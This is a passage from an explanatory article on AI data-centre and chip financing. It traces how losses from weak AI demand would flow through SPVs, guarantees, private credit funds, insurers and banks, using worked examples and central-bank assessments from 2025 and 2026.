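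Lenders could learn more from the labs' contracts than from their run rates. Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to move business customers onto non-cancellable multi-year deals, with fixed minimum spending in return for cheaper tokens. The discounts reduce revenue per token, but each deal guarantees some of the demand that a lender would otherwise have to forecast. The customer making that commitment may also have better credit than the lab.

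## Who loses money if demand falls short?

If an AI lab's customers spend less than it expected, the lab's shareholders lose first. The lab can keep paying rent with the cash they invested, and Anthropic could do so for years. Lenders are at risk if the lab runs out of cash and can't find new investors, or if it no longer needs the chips and has a way out of its contract.

### From the lab to the senior lenders

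Suppose an SPV buys $100 of chips with $10 from its owners, $20 from junior lenders at 9 percent and $70 from senior lenders at 6 percent. It leases the chips to a lab for five years at $22 a year, and the lab pays the running costs. Each year the SPV owes its senior lenders $16.60 in interest and principal and its junior lenders $1.80 in interest, which leaves $3.60 for the owners.

Soon after the lease begins, demand for AI falls short of expectations and chip rents halve. The lab asks to pay $17 a year instead of $22. The SPV has good reason to agree because another tenant would pay only $11. The senior lenders still receive everything they are owed, but the junior lenders get 40 cents instead of $1.80 and the owners get nothing. If the loans are private, outsiders may never hear about it.

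If the lab stops paying altogether, the SPV has to rent the chips to someone else. If they rent for $11 a year, the SPV falls $5.60 short of what it owes the senior lenders, even if the chips never stand idle. The senior lenders can then force a sale. A buyer who wants a 12 percent return and expects the chips to earn $11 a year for five years and nothing afterwards would pay about $40.

The senior lenders recover $40 of their $70, or 57 percent, from that sale. The junior lenders and the owners lose everything. If a guarantor has promised to contribute up to $30, the senior lenders recover all their money. The table shows other sale prices.

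| Sale price | Owners get | Junior lenders get | Senior lenders get from the sale | Guarantor adds | Senior lenders get in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | $5 | $20 | $70 | 0 | $70 |
| $80 | 0 | $10 | $70 | 0 | $70 |
| $60 | 0 | 0 | $60 | $10 | $70 |
| $40 | 0 | 0 | $40 | $30 | $70 |
| $30 | 0 | 0 | $30 | $30 | $60 |

The guarantee also affects when the lenders want to sell. At $40 the junior lenders would get nothing, so they would rather wait in case rents recover. The senior lenders might wait too if they had no guarantee, but with one they can accept a poor price and let the guarantor make up the difference. Every such sale lowers the value of other lenders' collateral. A guarantor can protect itself by reserving the right to take over the lease, as Broadcom did with Anthropic's first lease.

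When a neocloud stands between the lab and the lenders, more people share the loss. The neocloud's shareholders lose the equity they put into the SPV. If the neocloud guaranteed the loan in full, as CoreWeave did for its two most recent loans, the SPV's lenders can also claim any unpaid balance from the neocloud. The neocloud's unsecured bondholders then have to share its remaining assets with those lenders.

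### Why a guarantee can fail when lenders need it

The guarantor in the example adds $30 only if it can afford to. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the chips sell for just $40, and a 2 percent chance that the guarantor goes bankrupt and pays nothing. If these events are independent, both happen 0.2 percent of the time, and the senior lenders' expected loss is 6 cents. If the guarantor goes bankrupt only when the chips sell for $40, both happen 2 percent of the time, and the expected loss rises to 60 cents, still far less than the $3 the lenders would expect to lose without a guarantee.

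A guarantor that sells to the AI industry is closer to the second case, because a slump that forces it to pay out on its guarantee also cuts its sales. How much this matters depends on the guarantor's other income.

Meta's income depends less on AI demand than that of the other large guarantors. In 2025 it set up a joint venture for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, 80 percent owned by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl. According to 金融界's *AI债务风险比想象更高！科技巨头3000亿美元“表外担保”暗藏在脚注里* (2026), a Chinese news report, Meta leases the site for an initial four years and can renew. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to pay up to about $28 billion to cover a fall in the site's value. S&P rated the bonds of the project's special-purpose vehicle A+, one notch below Meta. Because Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor, the bondholders have no second company to claim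 from if it fails to pay. However, Meta could pay them out of advertising revenue even if it had no use for the site.

Nvidia depends on AI chips for most of its income, but could still pay OpenAI's rent in Ohio after a 90 percent fall in profit. Broadcom is less able to absorb losses. Its two promises on Anthropic's leases have a combined maximum of about $72.5 billion, nearly two years of its operating cash flow at the early 2026 rate. Its exposure won't reach that total, because Anthropic will have paid some rent on the first lease before all the chips for the second arrive. But if Anthropic failed, both promises would be affected, and Broadcom would also lose one of its largest sources of orders.

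Lenders who spread their money across several vehicles have a similar problem if the vehicles all depend on the same tenant. Schmedders (2026) describes this as "Different deals, same customer" in the subtitle of the commentary *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. Suppose an insurer holds ten loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default in a given year. If the defaults are independent, the chance of three or more in the same year is only about 1 percent. If all ten loans depend on one lab's rent, there is a 5 percent chance that all ten default together. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs much more capital to survive the second. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference, lists this concentration of tenants among the main risks to investors, along with obsolete equipment,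 construction delays and uncertain resale values.

### What the $3 trillion measures

In its November report, the Federal Reserve tried for the first time to add up the commitments that could pass losses on to the strongest companies. It covered Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Together they had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and had more than $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees, Lichtenberg reported. They had about $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets.

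Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, recalculated the total from the companies' own filings and got $3.18 trillion, slightly more than the figure it read off the Fed's chart.

| Obligations in mid-2026 | Amount | Notable items |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | $1,140bn | Microsoft, $329bn |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1,930bn | Alphabet, $707bn; Nvidia, $279bn |
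| Guarantees for other companies | $115bn | Alphabet, $51bn; Broadcom, $29bn; Meta, $28bn |

None of these sums is an estimate of losses. Most of the money is for things the companies are buying for themselves. Microsoft will get buildings for its rent, and some of Alphabet's contracts are for electricity and media content. The Fed also added up payments due over many years without discounting them. A 15-year lease at $10 billion a year would count as $150 billion, though at an interest rate of 6 percent the payments are worth $97 billion today.

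The guarantee figures are the most the companies could have to pay. Meta has recorded no liability for its Louisiana guarantee because it does not think a payment is probable. Some maximums also overlap. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Meta's rent and its guarantee are for the same buildings, and Meta adds the two together in its figure for maximum exposure.

Guarantees have grown quickly since the summer. Nvidia's guarantee for Ohio raised the total to about $220 billion. Broadcom's second deal for Anthropic added roughly $43.5 billion, and Nvidia's smaller guarantees rose by almost $10 billion, bringing the total to about $273 billion. If the guarantors had a one in five chance of paying half of that, their expected loss would be about $27 billion, less than 1 percent of the $3 trillion.

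The leases and purchase contracts could still cost the companies a lot. If the space Microsoft has agreed to lease were worth 30 percent less than the rent, Microsoft would overpay by about $99 billion over the life of the leases. Its landlords and their lenders would receive their money in full, and its shareholders would bear the loss. The Fed therefore has good reason to warn that these companies have more at stake than their balance sheets show, although $3 trillion is a poor measure of the additional risk.

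The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' combined debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, Morningstar reported. The Fed's figures for debt and other obligations add up to about $3.9 trillion, for a group that includes two chipmakers.

### Banks, insurers and funds

The largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies involved in AI financing, according to the Fed. EconoTimes lists these as large technology companies, data-centre developers, SPVs, private credit funds and electricity utilities. The total therefore counts a loan to Microsoft the same as a loan to a new developer with one site. If a tenth of the exposure defaulted and the banks lost 40 percent of it, they would lose about $40 billion. In its 2025 stress test, the Fed modelled more than $550 billion of losses at 22 large banks, and all of them stayed above their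 minimum capital requirements. An AI bust could coincide with a recession, though, so the banks might have to absorb both kinds of losses at once.

Much of the banks' risk is indirect, because they lend to private credit funds that lend to SPVs. Suppose a fund makes $100 of senior loans, using $50 from its investors and $50 borrowed from a bank. If every loan defaults and the fund recovers 57 percent, as in the example without a guarantee, it has $57 left. It repays the bank in full, and its investors get $7 of their $50. The bank loses money only if the fund recovers less than half of what it lent, which is quite possible if the loans are junior.

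Investors other than banks hold most of the riskier slices of the debt. Lichtenberg reports that these investors are high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt funds and business development companies (BDCs), which are American funds that lend mainly to smaller companies. A loss would affect these investors in different ways.

A life insurer can usually wait for repayment, but it has little capital relative to its investments. Suppose an insurer has $10 of capital for every $100 of investments, and $5 of those investments are senior chip loans without a guarantee. If the loans all default and it recovers 57 percent, it loses $2.15, or more than a fifth of its capital. If it held junior notes in the same SPVs instead, it would lose all $5, or half its capital. 樊 reports that the Fed found life insurers' leverage was still high by historical standards, which leaves them less room for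 such losses.

A fund whose investors can ask for their money back may have to sell loans before it has lost anything on them. Many funds limit quarterly withdrawals to avoid selling at bad prices, but investors who need cash then have to wait. According to 樊, the Fed found that BDC share prices had recently fallen, investors were withdrawing more than they put in, and funds were still restricting withdrawals. These funds hold many kinds of loans, and software companies are among their largest borrowers, so the withdrawals are not evidence that chip loans have gone bad. But they do leave some buyers of junior AI debt with less new money to lend.

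If an AI lab failed, a supplier with shares in it might have to write off the shares, pay on a guarantee and lose a customer, all at once. Hyperscalers and chip designers hold more than $100 billion of shares in AI labs and cloud start-ups, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), which summarises Fed governor Michael Barr's speech of 16 November. Barr said these stakes are small relative to the suppliers' balance sheets, but that the labs and start-ups depend on the money.

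### How the central banks' views differ

The main central banks all think banks could probably withstand a fall in AI investments. They disagree more about how far the trouble might spread.

The European Central Bank is the least worried about its own banks. In its *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), it judged that a fall in AI-related assets would do euro-area banks little direct harm but could affect them through their close links with funds and other non-banks. It also said that circular financing makes real demand hard to gauge. The Fed also considers the US banking system sound and resilient, though American banks lend far more to the companies in question.

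The Bank of England is more concerned about several things going wrong together. Early in November, Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee saw a greater chance of linked shocks and had named AI, private credit and borrowing by investors as risks. On 26 November, the committee went further in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), describing AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and saying that stress in one market was now more likely to spread to another. It worried that this could happen while energy prices and government debt were also causing trouble.

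Higher interest rates are one link between these risks, because they make it more expensive for AI companies to refinance their debt and for governments to borrow. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may itself be pushing up global real interest rates. If so, an AI bust would relieve some of that pressure, and the two risks would partly offset each other. A bust that began with rising rates would be worse than one that began with weak demand for AI.

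The BIS has concentrated on how the deals work, warning in June about poor disclosure and assets pledged more than once. In October, Eren added that companies were paying for a growing share of AI investment with long-term debt. Long-term debt spares the borrower from refinancing in a bad year, but if it outlasts the chips, repayment depends on what the borrower earns afterwards.

US prosecutors have accused executives of Tricolor, a car lender that collapsed in September 2025, of double pledging, or using the same loans as collateral with several lenders. Double pledging is harder with chips because American lenders can file a public notice of their claim on a borrower's equipment. But these notices often describe the collateral only in general terms, and they do not show how much the borrower owes or who is paying to rent the chips.

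### Could the system absorb a bust?

Barr was less concerned about direct losses because the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital. 樊 reports that banks' capital ratios are close to record highs, although rising interest rates have left them with large unrealised losses on fixed-rate investments. Barr also pointed out that the large cloud companies had not yet passed the telecom companies of the 1990s in cumulative investment or debt at the same stage of that boom. However, the Fed expects the pace of investment to overtake that of the telecom boom soon.

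In one week in November, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, Morningstar reported, well over three times the $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank of England saw little effect on other markets. Shareholders can evidently absorb very large losses without setting off a crisis. But no major lab stopped paying its rent that week, so the episode is little evidence of what would happen to the loans if one did.

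Investors who buy shares with borrowed money are more vulnerable. When prices fall, their lenders may demand more collateral, forcing them to sell whatever they can. Suppose a hedge fund owns $100 of shares, $80 of which it bought with borrowed money. A 10 percent fall cuts its own stake from $20 to $10. To return to $4 of debt for every $1 of its own money, it must sell $40 of shares, which pushes prices down further. According to 樊, the Fed found that hedge funds' leverage was the highest since its data began in 2013 and was concentrated in a small number of funds. Barr warned of such forced selling, and the Bank of England said hedge funds had already amplified some of the recent falls.

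Hedge funds also own many government bonds. If they sell those to cover losses on AI shares, governments and mortgage borrowers could face higher interest rates even though they have nothing to do with AI. *AI might be in its bubble phase*, Place's September article for American Banker, warns that banks' losses on AI lending could also hurt the rest of the economy.

A bust could also do damage without any defaults, because companies would stop building. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the planned US buildout would require investment of about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Cutting that in half would remove spending equal to 1.8 percent of GDP a year. US output would fall by less at first, because much of the equipment is imported, but construction workers and electrical suppliers would lose work. Barr expects that disappointing returns would slow the economy by reducing both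 investment and consumer spending.

The case that the financial system could absorb a bust is therefore fairly strong for banks and for debts owed by the hyperscalers, but weaker for junior lenders and for insurers with large holdings of similar loans. Outsiders can't fully check it because they can't see who holds most of the private debt. Barr warned that this lack of information could make a sell-off worse, since investors who don't know where the losses are may pull out of everything that looks similar.

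### Defaults and failed deals so far

No lender appears to have publicly reported a missed payment on a large AI chip loan. The known problems are smaller breaches of loan terms and deals that changed or fell through.

CoreWeave disclosed before its 2025 share sale that it had broken some terms of its $7.5 billion loan from 2024, and that its lenders had waived the breaches. At the end of 2025, after delays at a data-centre developer held up new capacity, it also agreed looser terms for DDTL 3.0, the loan behind its OpenAI contract. In both cases the lenders preferred to keep a growing borrower going, which is usually sensible while rents are high. They may be less patient if rents fall, because the collateral would lose value while they waited.

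Blue Owl decided in December 2025 not to fund a Michigan data centre that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. Oracle said the developer had chosen a different investor. KBRA later rated $14 billion of notes for a Michigan data centre, probably the same one, which would mean the project found other funding. Other deals, such as Nvidia's proposed $100 billion investment in OpenAI, shrank before anyone had lent against them.

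This record is good but short. Most of the debt dates from 2025 and 2026, the chips are fairly new, and rents rose for most of that time. Loans made in a boom usually go bad only later, when borrowers can no longer refinance. A private lender can also postpone a default by extending the loan or adding unpaid interest to the debt, and outsiders may not find out for a long time.

### What authorities have done

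Authorities have mostly responded by studying the risks. Lichtenberg reported that Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said in November that staff had begun to model several scenarios for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment. The Fed's annual stress test already covers the large banks' exposures, and Barr urged banks to keep monitoring trading partners that have large positions in AI.

The Bank of England is asking private equity and private credit firms, banks and institutional investors how they would respond to a severe global downturn. The exercise is meant to show how funds and insurers would behave, which a bank stress test cannot do. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee backed the plan in its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025), and the Bank expects to publish the results in early 2027. The exercise covers private markets in general, so it may not isolate AI debt, but it could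 reveal whether many firms are counting on selling the same assets to the same buyers. The ECB wants rules for funds and other non-banks to take account of the whole financial system, not just the safety of each firm.

Capital requirements have not tightened in the same way. The Bank of England has kept the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks can use in a downturn, at 2 percent and its benchmark for major banks' capital at 13 percent. It also plans to lower some capital floors, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). In its December 2025 record, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee supported changes to UK insurance rules that encourage insurers to invest more in productive assets. Insurers had promised £100 billion of such investment over ten years. Infrastructure needs long-term investors, but the same policy can lead insurers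 to buy debt that is hard to value.

US regulators have paid more attention to whether the credit ratings on insurers' investments can be trusted. Since January 2026, staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners have been able to challenge a rating if their own assessment of the debt differs by at least three notches. If they moved a Baa2 chip loan down three notches to Ba2, the insurer's basic capital charge on it would triple. In 2024, the association also raised life insurers' capital charge on residual tranches, the slices of a debt pool that are paid last, from 30 to 45 percent. These changes apply to all kinds of debt and were not a response to AI chips.

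Disclosure has changed the least. Guarantors already have to publish the most they could owe, and Cape Fear Advisors used those figures to reconstruct the Fed's total. But none of these measures requires a private SPV to publish its tenant, its repayment schedule or the conditions of its guarantee. An insurer would need all three to judge whether ten loans are ten separate risks.
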